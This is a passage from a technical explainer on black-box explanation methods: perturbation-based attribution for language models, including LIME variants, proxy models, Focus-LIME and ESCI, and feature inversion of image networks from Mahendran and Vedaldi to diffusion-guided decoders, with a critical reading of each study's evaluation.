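This score requires more than the text of the answer. A perturbed prompt can make the original answer very unlikely, so the interface has to return probabilities for unlikely tokens too, and a list of the top few may not include them. The model's owner has all of them. An outsider who sees only text has to compare each new answer with the original, and can choose among several measures:

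- Cosine similarity compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
- BERTScore matches each token in one answer with the most similar token in the other.
- BARTScore is the probability that a second, openly available model would produce the original answer if it were given the new one.
- An entailment score is a classifier's estimate of whether one answer logically implies the other.

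Similarity scores and entailment classifiers can give different results. "Illinois law governs this contract" and "Illinois law does not govern this contract" share most of their words, so a similarity score may barely change when a deletion reverses the answer. A good entailment classifier would detect the contradiction.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues fitted explanations to different scores for a small summarisation model whose probabilities they could see. They deleted the parts of the input that each explanation ranked highest and measured the effect with three of the scores. An explanation generally did best when the test used the score it had been fitted to. Explanations fitted to the log-probability did well in all three tests, so the researchers recommend that score wherever it is available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore came closest to it.

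In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 54.5 per cent judged the BERTScore explanation more faithful and 35.2 per cent preferred the log-probability one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that explanations may therefore sometimes be no worse when only the model's text is available. The survey is weak evidence, because participants could see which explanation looked reasonable but not which parts of the input had affected the model.

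SHAP also needs a score. According to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text. They can be computed from any score, but the result is harder to interpret when they fairly divide BERTScore points among the words of a prompt than when they divide a probability.

### Noise, broken prompts and cost

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a similarity score varies between repeated answers with a standard deviation of 0.1, an examiner would need about 32 answers with a given sentence in the prompt and 32 without it to measure that sentence's effect with a standard error of 0.025. Scoring the probability of the original answer avoids this noise because the model generates nothing new.

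Deleting random words also creates prompts that no user would write. "Which state's law governs this agreement?" may become "Which law this?", and a model's response to these fragments may be a poor guide to how it handles real questions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used another language model to fill the gaps with plausible words, but found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement. Deleting whole sentences keeps the rest of the prompt grammatical, though it may leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to.

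Even a clean deletion can mislead a reader. If the model learned a fact in training, it may give the same answer after the examiner deletes the sentence that states it. The sentence then correctly gets a low weight, because the model could answer without it, but the model may still have used the sentence when it was there.

Every perturbed prompt also costs money. An explanation based on 1,000 perturbed prompts of 2,000 tokens each uses 2 million input tokens. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the prompts cost $5 and answers of 100 tokens each add $1. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, at $0.15 and $0.60 per million, the total would be $0.36. Six dollars is not much for one disputed decision, but explaining 50 answers with GPT-4o would cost $300. Newer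 models have overtaken both, and prices change often, so the token count will stay useful longer than the dollar amounts.

### Testing large pieces first

An examiner can save queries by testing large pieces of the prompt before small ones. MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores whole sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of large and small pieces. Its version of LIME, C-LIME, sends ten perturbed prompts per piece, while LIME by default sends thousands regardless of the number of pieces. C-LIME also removes at most three pieces at a time, which keeps the samples close to the original prompt.

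For a document of 30 sentences with five phrases each, testing all 150 phrases would require 1,500 queries. MExGen would first use 300 queries to test the sentences. If it then split the top three into phrases, it would have 27 sentences and 15 phrases to test, which would take another 420 queries and bring the total to 720.

The main baseline was PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default method for text. The table gives the area under a curve of how far the score falls as an examiner removes up to 20 per cent of the tokens, starting with the most important. A higher number means the explanation found more influential parts.

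| Model and task | C-LIME | Removing one component at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBart, XSum news summaries | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| DistilBart, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Flan-UL2, XSum news summaries | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large, questions about a paragraph | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

Removing one component at a time takes one query per component, a tenth as many as C-LIME, and came within about 1.3 points of C-LIME on three of the five rows. An outsider on a tight budget might reasonably start with this method.

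Flan-UL2 is the closest of these to a secret model, because the researchers reached it through an API that returned only text. They scored each new summary by the probability that DistilBart, the other summarisation model, assigned to the original summary when given the new one. They used this score both to fit the explanations and to test them, so the test measures Flan-UL2's behaviour only through DistilBart's probabilities. PartitionSHAP used the same score, so the comparison between the methods is fair, but neither method could register a change in the summaries that left those probabilities the same. The results for the other two models are more reassuring, because C-LIME could outperform PartitionSHAP on log-probability even when the researchers had fitted C-LIME to BERTScore.

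### Sending the queries to a proxy

The examiner can save more by using a proxy model, a cheaper model that answers the perturbed prompts in place of the hidden one. This works only if the two models respond similarly to the same changes, and Liu and colleagues check that in two steps:

1. Before using a proxy for a task, they explain up to 50 inputs with each model and measure how often the explanations predict the hidden model's answers to perturbed prompts. The proxy passes if a statistical test, at a confidence level of 99 per cent, finds its explanations at least 90 per cent as accurate as the direct ones.
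2. For each new input, they use the proxy only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise they run the explanation on the hidden model.

Each explanation used 1,000 samples, and the reported overall saving was 88.2 per cent. The cost of explaining GPT-4o with LIME fell by an average of 89 per cent across the proxies that passed when the model classified the sentiment of sentences, but by 71 per cent when it answered multiple-choice questions.

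The first step rightly tests explanations against the hidden model's own answers. But the 90 per cent threshold is easier to reach than it may seem, for the same reason that a rule refusing every loan applicant can have high fidelity. If the hidden model gives its usual answer to 85 per cent of the perturbed prompts, always predicting that answer is right 85 per cent of the time. That is about 90 per cent of the accuracy of a direct explanation that is right 94 per cent of the time.

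A practical test shows more clearly what the proxy loses. Liu and colleagues used explanations to choose which worked examples to delete from a GPT-4o prompt while keeping at least 90 per cent of its performance. Across eight tasks, a proxy's explanations allowed 91.7 per cent as much deletion as GPT-4o's own. But random deletion allowed 76 per cent as much, so the proxy provided about two-thirds of the benefit that GPT-4o's explanations had over chance.

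*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the hidden model, GPT-4o mini, only once, to get its answer to the full prompt. It then uses an open model, Qwen-8B, to calculate how the probability of that answer changes as words or sentences are removed from the prompt. Since GPT-4o mini contributes only the text of its answer, the method would produce the same explanation for any two hidden models that gave the same answer, even if they had relied on different parts of the prompt.

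Their evaluation could not reveal such an error. The researchers labelled the five words they considered most influential in each of 50 general-knowledge questions. RoPE-LIME matched these labels with an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for gSMILE, which sends every perturbed prompt to GPT-4o mini. But the labels record which words people thought should matter, so an accurate explanation would have scored badly if GPT-4o mini had relied on different words. RoPE-LIME may help a reader find the relevant part of a prompt, but these results do not show that it explains the hidden model.

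### Focus-LIME

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, use the proxy only to decide which parts of a long prompt are worth testing. Their example is a 6,000-word contract and a question about which state's law governs it. If every word is a component, the surrogate has 6,000 weights to estimate, and 1,000 samples are far too few to separate the important words from the rest. Focus-LIME reduces the number of weights in four steps:

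1. It splits the document into paragraphs and runs LIME on the proxy to score them.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring paragraphs, splits them into sentences, scores those with the proxy, and continues until the selected text is short enough.
3. It sends perturbed prompts to the hidden model. Each word in the selected text has a 50 per cent chance of deletion, and the rest of the document stays as it was.
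4. It fits a linear surrogate to the hidden model's outputs, with weights only for the selected words.

If 100 words remain after the second step, 1,000 samples provide ten for each weight.

The experiments used yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. The hidden models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and the main proxy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model small enough to run on consumer hardware. The natural score to fit for such questions is the probability of the model's original answer. The tests also use this probability, so an outsider repeating them would need an interface that returns probabilities, or many repeated answers from which to estimate them.

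To test an explanation, Liu and colleagues deleted its highest-ranked words from the document and recorded how far the hidden model's probability for its original answer fell. The table gives the average fall over deletions of one to 100 words.

| Method | GPT-4o, contracts | GPT-4o, papers | DeepSeek V3, contracts | DeepSeek V3, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on the hidden model, 1,000 samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
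| LIME on the proxy alone, 10,000 samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME without a proxy | 0.489 | 0.291 | 0.535 | 0.273 |
| Focus-LIME with Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.481 | 0.287 | 0.524 | 0.287 |

These results measure the hidden models, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 themselves answered the shortened documents. The fit and the test both use the probability of "yes", but this overlap matters less than it does with text similarity, because that probability is what the examiner wants to explain. The effect is also large. Deleting the top ten words from a contract lowered GPT-4o's probability of "yes" by 0.22 on average, and deleting the top 100 lowered it by 0.75.

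The zeros warrant more caution because both baselines score exactly zero with every model, document type and number of deletions reported. Deleting a few irrelevant words from a long contract could plausibly change nothing, but such uniform results are surprising. Testing a stronger baseline, such as MExGen, on the same contracts would be useful.

It is also unclear how many queries the proxy saves. Liu and colleagues say that Focus-LIME needs notably fewer queries than selecting the text with the hidden model, but they do not state how many it sent. They also describe the version without a proxy inconsistently, saying in one place that the hidden model selects the text and in another that the algorithm perturbs the whole document without selecting any text. The first description is more likely, because the second would be close to ordinary LIME, which scored zero.

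The deletion test cannot show what the proxy left out. If Qwen discards a paragraph that GPT-4o relies on, the explanation cannot include any words from that paragraph, but deleting the words it does include may still lower the answer's probability. An examiner could check for this by deleting all the discarded text at once and querying the hidden model again. If the answer's probability falls sharply, the proxy discarded text that the hidden model relies on.

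Two further experiments are less informative. When Focus-LIME could name twice as many words as expert lawyers had highlighted in a contract, it found 91 per cent of the highlighted words. Like the labels for RoPE-LIME, the highlights show where the evidence is, which may differ from what the model used. In the other experiment, on film reviews, narrowing the set of words that LIME could delete improved the results by 11.4 per cent on average. But the researchers compared the original set with the best of many narrower ones, so some improvement was likely even if narrowing had no benefit.

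### Sentence attribution with an energy-based model

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) present ESCI, a method that explains one or more chosen sentences of an answer by selecting sentences from the prompt. ESCI sends most of its queries in advance. It first collects 20,000 prompts with the hidden model's answers, then trains a network to give each pair an energy, a number that should be low when the prompt and answer belong together.

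The training contrasts each genuine pair with wrong ones, such as the same prompt with a human's answer, or part of one prompt with part of the answer to another. With E for the energy, the loss for a genuine pair is:

loss = −log [exp(−E(genuine)/0.1) / (exp(−E(genuine)/0.1) + Σ exp(−E(wrong)/0.1))]

If there is one wrong pair and its energy is 0.1 higher, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss shrinks as the difference between the two energies grows, so training increases that difference.

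A second network, the interpreter, then learns to give each prompt sentence a value m between 0 and 1. It minimises:

E(selected sentences, target) − E(remaining sentences, target) + 0.005 × Σ m

The first two terms favour a selection that fits the target sentence well and leaves behind sentences that fit it badly. The third keeps the selection short. ESCI uses the same two networks for every prompt, so it is not a local surrogate in LIME's sense. Its score measures how compatible two texts are rather than how an answer changes after a deletion. Like the COMPAS approximations, it learns mainly from recorded inputs and outputs. A prompt sentence may score highly because it concerns the same subject as the answer, whether or not the model used it. Rezaee and colleagues designed the contrasts between parts of prompts and parts of answers to reduce this risk. Shortened prompts can also make the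 energies unreliable, so during training the researchers periodically send prompts containing only the selected sentences to the hidden model and adjust the energy network to the new answers.

Once trained, the ESCI interpreter needs no further queries. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that LIME would match ESCI's 20,000 queries after 20 prompts, because it would use 1,000 for each. That count appears to leave out the periodic queries during ESCI's training. The comparison also depends on a version of LIME that uses many queries. At C-LIME's rate of ten queries per component, a prompt with 15 sentences takes 150, and the total would reach 20,000 only after 134 prompts. An outsider would also have to train ESCI separately for each hidden model, and training took about 30 hours on two graphics processors.

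The main test used short biographies that two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had written from lists of facts. Rezaee and colleagues prompted the model once with only the selected facts and once with only the others. They measured how well each new text preserved the target sentence and subtracted the second result from the first. The table shows this difference under three measures, with Llama's result before Gemma's.

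| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 / 0.228 | 0.023 / 0.023 | 0.124 / 0.204 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 / 0.250 | 0.301 / 0.298 | 0.421 / 0.421 |
| Matching words and names | 0.060 / 0.180 | 0.240 / 0.247 | 0.725 / 0.725 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 / 0.289 | −0.099 / −0.065 | −0.147 / 0.014 |
| Random selection | −0.244 / −0.283 | −0.107 / −0.152 | −0.180 / −0.130 |

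ESCI is much better than random selection, but LIME does better than ESCI in all six comparisons. A simple search for shared words, which requires no queries, also beats ESCI on two of the three measures. ESCI's entailment gap exceeds that of the model's own explanations for Llama but not for Gemma, although Rezaee and colleagues state the result without this exception. Their results also suggest that LIME loses little when it uses only text. For Llama, the entailment gap was 0.149 for a version that used the model's probabilities and 0.131 for the text-only version.

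The gap depends partly on how many sentences a method selects. Selecting every fact would mean comparing the full prompt with an empty one, which would probably produce a large gap without identifying which facts matter. The researchers kept every sentence with a positive score, so the methods could select different numbers of sentences. A fairer comparison would have each method select the same number.

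Rezaee and colleagues fitted text-only LIME to BERTScore because fitting it to cosine similarity would have given it an unfair advantage in the cosine test. But both measures compare embeddings, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the two rank components very similarly, so part of LIME's large lead on cosine similarity may come from this overlap. ESCI also overlaps with the cosine test because it represents sentences with the same embedding model, though its low score there suggests that this helped little. Entailment is the more independent measure, and LIME leads on it by only about 0.02.

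None of these deletion tests involved a secret model. GPT-4o mini was the only closed model that Rezaee and colleagues explained with ESCI, and for it they compared ESCI's choices of important prompt sentences with those of other language models. ESCI's first choice was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's top choices in 75 per cent of cases. Such agreement shows that a selection is plausible, but GPT-4o mini might have relied on something else.

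In one of their examples, a user asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and ends with "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the answer, ESCI gives the final request a value of 0.82 and the question 0.18, while Gemini gives the request 0.20 and the question 0.80. Either could be right, since the request may explain the sentence's childish style and the question may explain its subject. Removing one sentence of the prompt at a time and sending the rest to GPT-4o mini several times would show how much each sentence affected the answer.

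## Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion of an image network

LIME and similar methods alter an input and record how the model's output changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead take the values that one layer of a network computes from a photograph and search for other images that would produce nearly the same values.

### Searching for an image

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the photograph, x₀, through the network as far as the chosen layer and record its representation, Φ₀.
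2. Fill a new image, x, with random noise. The search does not use the photograph again.
3. Compute the new image's representation, Φ(x), and its distance from Φ₀.
4. Compute the gradient of that distance for every number in the image.
5. Change all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then return to step 3.

The search takes several hundred rounds. Each change also includes nine-tenths of the previous one, which helps the search keep moving in a useful direction.

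Step 1 needs the network's internal activations and step 4 needs gradients through the model, so a secret model's owner can run the method but an outsider with black-box access cannot.

The search minimises this objective:

E(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ(α) × R(α) + λ(V) × R(V)

The first term is the normalised loss. Its numerator is the sum of the squared differences between the two representations, and its denominator is the squared size of the target. The loss is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a representation of all zeros. Without the division, the loss would be much larger for layers that produce large numbers than for layers that produce small ones, so the same regularisers would be too weak for the former and too strong for the latter.

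The other two terms are regularisers, each with its strength set by its own λ. They are necessary because a network trained to classify pictures discards much of the fine detail that makes a picture look natural. Ideally, the search would include only natural images, but nobody has an exact definition of that set, so Mahendran and Vedaldi use two simple substitutes.

The α-norm keeps the numbers in the image within a normal range:

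R(α) = Σ |x(i)|^α, with α = 6

Here x(i) is the difference between a pixel value and the average. Because this difference is raised to the sixth power, doubling it makes the pixel's penalty 64 times as large, so the penalty hardly affects ordinary values but strongly discourages extreme ones.

Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(V) = Σ ((x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²)^(β/2)

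The exponent β determines how strongly sharp edges are penalized relative to gradual changes in brightness. If brightness has to rise by 10 along a row of pixels, the penalty with β = 1 is 10 whether the rise is a single jump or ten steps of 1. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the jump but still 10 for the ten steps, so the search spreads the change out. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. They used β = 2, which removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

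### A representation that adds two numbers

A very small model shows what the search can and cannot recover. The model takes two numbers as input and represents them by their sum, x₁ + x₂. The original input is (4, 0), so the target representation is 4.

Without a regulariser, the loss is (x₁ + x₂ − 4)², and its gradient is the same for both numbers, so gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts. From a random start at (1, 0), with a step size of 0.1, the search moves to (1.6, 0.6), then to (1.96, 0.96), and settles at (2.5, 1.5). From (0, 3) it settles at (0.5, 3.5). Both results match the target exactly, but neither is the original input. They show the representation's invariance, meaning the changes to the input that leave the representation the same. Here, the representation depends only on the sum, so the search brings the sum to 4 but leaves the difference between the numbers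 at its random starting value.

Now add a regulariser that favours small numbers:

E = (x₁ + x₂ − 4)² + λ × (x₁² + x₂²)

The minimum is at x₁ = x₂ = 4 / (2 + λ), wherever the search starts.

| λ | Reconstruction | Sum | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1.99, 1.99) | 3.98 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | (1.90, 1.90) | 3.81 | 4.8% |
| 1 | (1.33, 1.33) | 2.67 | 33% |

With λ at 0.1, the representation is off by about 5 per cent, but the recovered input, (1.90, 1.90), is far from the true one, (4, 0). The search returns it instead of the true input because its objective is lower, at 0.76 compared with 1.6.

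The equality of the two numbers comes entirely from the regulariser. Someone who got (1.90, 1.90) from every random start might wrongly conclude that the representation records two equal numbers. A regulariser that favoured inputs with a single non-zero number would return (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the representation could not show which was right. Strengthening a regulariser also makes the match worse, which helps explain the errors that Mahendran and Vedaldi measured on real images.

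### Older image representations

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested the method on two hand-designed image representations. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) records the directions of edges in small cells of a picture, and dense SIFT does something similar. Both algorithms are public, but the researchers still rebuilt them as neural networks to make their derivatives easier to compute.

They inverted the representations of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The error they report, which differs from the normalised loss, is the distance between the reconstruction's representation and the target, divided by the average distance between the representations of two test photographs. An error of 100 per cent would mean that the reconstruction was no closer to its target than one photograph typically is to another.

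Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had an average error of 28 per cent on HOG. HOGgle, an earlier method that had learned to turn HOG representations into pictures, had an error of 66 per cent but was faster, taking two or three seconds per image compared with a minute for the new method. HOGgle's designers had tried a direct search and found it no better than HOGgle. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute their success to better regularisers and to having the derivatives.

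The comparison favours the search in one respect, because the search minimises the distance between representations, which is almost what the error measures, while HOGgle learned to predict the picture. But Mahendran and Vedaldi also judged their pictures to be better than HOGgle's.

A second comparison shows that the error is a poor guide to how detailed the reconstructed picture is. The error was 10.7 per cent for a variant of HOG that divides each edge between neighbouring directions and 10.9 per cent for dense SIFT, but the reconstructions from SIFT were much more detailed. A search can match two representations equally well even though one contains more information about the photograph.

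### A network of 20 layers

The main experiment used a close copy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The researchers count 20 layers, but only eight have learned weights. The others perform fixed operations, such as taking the largest value in a small area. The convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the picture. The three fully connected layers near the end combine information from the whole picture, and the last of them produces 1,000 numbers, one for each class the network can recognise.

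Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer for 100 photographs outside the network's training data. They repeated the experiment with three strengths of total variation and chose one for each layer. The table gives the average error at five of the layers.

| Layer | Weak (λ = 0.5) | Medium (λ = 5) | Strong (λ = 50) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | Weak |
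| 9, third convolution | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | Medium |
| 13, fifth convolution | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% | Strong |
| 16, first fully connected | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | Strong |
| 20, final class scores | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | Strong |

The last layer had the lowest error under the chosen settings, 8.5 per cent, but its reconstructions looked much less like the photographs than those from early layers. The first few layers gave almost exact copies. The remaining convolutional layers gave recognisable photographs that became blurrier with depth. The fully connected layers gave arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the original, and some parts were still identifiable at the last layer.

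The error is probably low at the end of the network because the task is easier there. The search can adjust 154,587 numbers in the image to match only 1,000, so a great many images will fit. Similarly, a search in the two-number example can match the sum perfectly and still find the wrong input.

Weakening the regulariser lowered the last layer's error from 8.5 to 5.3 per cent, because the search no longer had to sacrifice accuracy for smoothness, but the images barely resembled anything natural. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the network has "strong non-natural confounders", patterns that look meaningless to a person but have nearly the same representation as a photograph. These patterns are a real property of the network, but they are less useful for understanding how it treats the photographs it will normally receive. The regulariser keeps the search away from them.

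The researchers chose the regulariser's strength partly by eye, because they wanted pictures that people could interpret. As with LIME's settings, the owner of a secret model could choose the strength that gives the most convenient picture, but with inversion outsiders cannot check the choice by repeating the search.

### What changes between reconstructions

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times from different noise, because a single reconstruction does not show which features the layer kept and which came from the starting noise or the regulariser. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the last two layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts, in different positions and at different sizes. The network's final scores thus depend little on the position or number of the parts. The researchers write that the network keeps "just a sketch of the objects",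 which is evidently enough to classify them.

Differences between reconstructions are stronger evidence than similarities. If the bird stands in different places in two images with nearly the same representation, the layer does not record the bird's position precisely. But if every reconstruction is smooth, the total variation regulariser may be the cause, just as the regulariser in the small example made the two numbers equal every time. Even the differences need some caution, because the representations match only approximately.

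The method can also invert part of a layer. When the researchers used only the central five-by-five block of a layer's outputs, the reconstruction sometimes filled a much smaller area than the part of the photograph that could in principle affect those outputs. In another test, they inverted two groups of channels that the network processes separately in its early layers. One group had specialised in colour and the other in fine differences of brightness, although nobody had designed them to. An engineer could use either test to trace where a kind of information goes in a network.

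### Natural pre-images

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, extended the method and tested it more thoroughly. A pre-image is any input that produces a given representation, and a natural pre-image is one that also looks like a photograph. The new version randomly shifts the image by a few pixels at each step, an idea from Google engineers that generally gives sharper results. It also sets an absolute limit on pixel values.

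The HOG errors in this paper are 36.6 per cent for the search and 60.1 per cent for HOGgle. These figures are not directly comparable with those of the first paper, because this one measures error relative to the size of the target representation. HOGgle's figure also differs between the two papers, even though the method is the same.

An error of 10 or 20 per cent might be large enough to change how the network classifies a picture, so the researchers ran the reconstructions through AlexNet. With a suitable regulariser, AlexNet assigned them to the same class as the original photographs more than 80 per cent of the time for most layers. The researchers also ran the search 24 times for each of 24 photographs. The errors varied little between runs, except with the strongest regulariser, which they recommend for the deepest layers.

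A study with 13 people tested the value of the regularisers. Each participant saw pairs of reconstructions from the same layer and picked the one whose content was easier to understand. Some regularisation was always better than none, and for very deep layers people preferred a lot of it. The study did not test whether participants learned anything correct about the network, and a regulariser can make a picture clearer by adding smooth areas that are not determined by the layer's output.

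The paper also covers two newer networks. In VGG-VD-16, which has many more convolutional layers than AlexNet, the reconstructions lost detail more gradually. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer showed its legs in slightly different positions. For an abstract painting, the texture survived, but the edges, corners and patches of colour moved from one reconstruction to the next. In a reconstruction from a deeper layer, a monkey's eye was about 20 per cent larger than in the photograph.

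Some reconstructions contained large green areas. The researchers attribute these to the networks, since the regularisers treat all colours alike. This reasoning is sensible, because such regularisers cannot by themselves explain why one colour dominates.

### Information kept and information used

A layer may keep a detail that plays no part in the decision. Suppose that one layer of a bank's model produces two numbers, an applicant's income and age, and the next layer computes the score from income alone. Inverting the first layer would recover the age perfectly, although age has no effect on the decision. Likewise, a reconstruction that showed both an animal and snow would not reveal which of them had led the wolf-and-husky classifier to output "wolf". LIME tests this directly by hiding the snow.

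Finding a sensitive detail in the early layers reveals particularly little about the decision, because the first layers of AlexNet, and probably those of most image networks, keep almost the whole photograph.

Invariance is more useful because if two images with the flamingo in different places have almost the same class scores, its position made little difference to the result, at least for those images. That partly answers one of the questions Doshi-Velez and colleagues want explanations to answer, which is whether changing a factor would have changed the outcome. But the search selects which changes to show, and it may never produce the one that a person affected by the decision cares about.

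A detail may be missing from a reconstruction because the layer discarded it, because the regulariser smoothed it away, or because the search stopped at a poor solution. One blurred reconstruction is therefore not enough to support an owner's claim that a layer has discarded all trace of a person's face. The claim would be more convincing if several searches with different regularisers also failed to recover the face, though a better method might still succeed.

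An outsider can check a small part of what an owner publishes. Suppose the owner claims that two images have the same representation at some layer. If that is true and the network passes information only forwards, the images must also produce the same output. The outsider can submit both images, and a large difference between the answers would disprove the claim. Matching answers would not confirm it, because the images could have different representations at that layer and still end up in the same class.

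### Natural-looking images from modern encoders

Researchers have since applied inversion to encoders, networks that mainly produce representations for other systems to use. One of the best known, OpenAI's CLIP, represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers that can be compared. According to *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026), deeper layers in vision transformers, the design behind many modern encoders, keep the meaning of a picture but lose its appearance and spatial detail, a trend similar to the one in older networks.

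In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) inverted CLIP with gradients. When they adjusted the pixels directly, the image matched the target representation almost perfectly but looked like noise, as the AlexNet inversions had with a weak regulariser. They then built the image as a sum of images at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjusted them all together. With small random shifts and added noise, this method produced coherent pictures. CLIP reduces the 150,528 numbers in an image to 512, yet the reconstructions often preserved the content and style of the original.

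Detail in the images can come from sources other than the 512 numbers, even though this method uses no model trained to generate images. In another experiment, Fort and Whitaker used the representation of the caption "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" as the target and obtained four different pictures, each with its own plume and landscape. There was no original photograph, so these details must have come from what CLIP's weights contain about volcanoes in general, from the random start, and from the way the method builds an image. The same sources can supply details when the target comes from a photograph.

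How an encoder was trained also affects the result. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports searches for images that match a text prompt. Searches using ordinary CLIP models mainly produced noise, but those using versions trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their input produced recognisable features of the thing described. Non-natural confounders therefore depend partly on the network, and training it differently can reduce them.

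### Generative models as regularisers

Total variation only favors smooth pictures. A generative model trained on a very large number of photographs has learned what pictures usually look like, so it can act as a much stronger prior, which is a set of assumptions about the image made before the search uses the representation. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step.

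Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, trained an add-on that guides a diffusion model using the last feature map of an image classifier, a representation that still records roughly where in the picture each feature occurs. Their system generates an image in 50 steps and needs no gradients through the classifier, but it needs the classifier's feature maps for a large set of training images, which black-box access does not provide. Each classifier and layer also requires its own training run, which took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors.

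The researchers tested three classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the cosine similarity between the feature maps of the original and the reconstruction, and checked whether the classifier gave both images the same top class. They repeated the test with pooled features, which average each feature over the whole picture and so lose its location. In a separate test, they gave the diffusion model only the name of a class. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised that class in the resulting image.

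| Classifier | Similarity, full map | Same class, full map | Similarity, pooled | Same class, pooled | Class recognised, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% | 72% |

Neukirch and colleagues regard the full-map results for the two newer classifiers as very good alignment. The similarity is well above that for pooled features but far from 1, and the images look more convincing than you would expect from these numbers. The diffusion model makes the images look natural, and it can do so with little information from the representation.

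The last column also shows that agreement on the class is weak evidence of a faithful reconstruction. ResNet50 recognised the intended class in 68 per cent of the images made from a class name, though these contain nothing from any particular photograph. It repeated its original answer for only 63 per cent of the reconstructions from its own feature maps. The two tests are not identical, since the first uses the class in the prompt as the correct answer and the second uses the classifier's earlier prediction. Still, a generator could do well on this measure by drawing a typical toucan whenever a feature map contained evidence of a toucan, without reproducing the one in the photograph.

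Better evidence comes from details that the generator could not have guessed. Neukirch and colleagues found that reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 usually matched the composition, colours and fine details of the original, while those from ResNet50 had the right layout but often the wrong colours and textures. Since the same diffusion model produced all of them, the difference suggests that the newer classifiers keep more of this information. For artistic images unlike those in ImageNet, the content remained recognisable but the style departed further from the original, as one would expect if the generator fell back on the kinds of picture it had learned to produce.

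### Details the layer never kept

No prior can recover information that is absent from the representation. In the two-number example, adding 1 to x₁ and subtracting 1 from x₂ leaves the sum unchanged, so no method can detect the change from the sum. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this principle to enlarging low-resolution pictures. In one example, changing the state of some buildings barely affected the low-resolution picture, so no decoder could determine their state from it. Removing a group of houses left a clear trace, and in that case a decoder consistent with the low-resolution picture could be trusted.

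A strong prior fills such gaps with something likely. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artefacts from plausible details that the measurement does not support. The plausible details are more dangerous when inversion serves as an explanation, because viewers can see that a blurred patch in one of Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures is uncertain but can't tell by looking which parts of a sharp face from a diffusion model are.

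The prior can also enter indirectly. *MIMIC* (2025) inverts vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, to show what they associate with a word such as "airliner". The search uses statistics of how an encoder responds to pictures of the named object, which can come from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. If the result for "school bus" is yellow, the colour may reflect the vision-language model, the generated pictures, or both.

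Some image-editing systems deliberately separate the two sources of detail. The system in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reconstructs a picture from its representation and a second code, which contains details the representation does not specify, such as pose, layout and texture. This is useful for changing one feature while preserving the rest. But an accurate reconstruction from both codes would not show that the representation alone contained the pose or the texture.

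One remedy is to generate several images from the same representation, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did with different noise. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a decoder for CLIP that does this, and notes that differences between its images help to show what CLIP leaves out. The warning about similarities still applies, because if nearly every kitchen photograph in the training data contained a window, the generator might add one every time, whether or not the representation recorded it.

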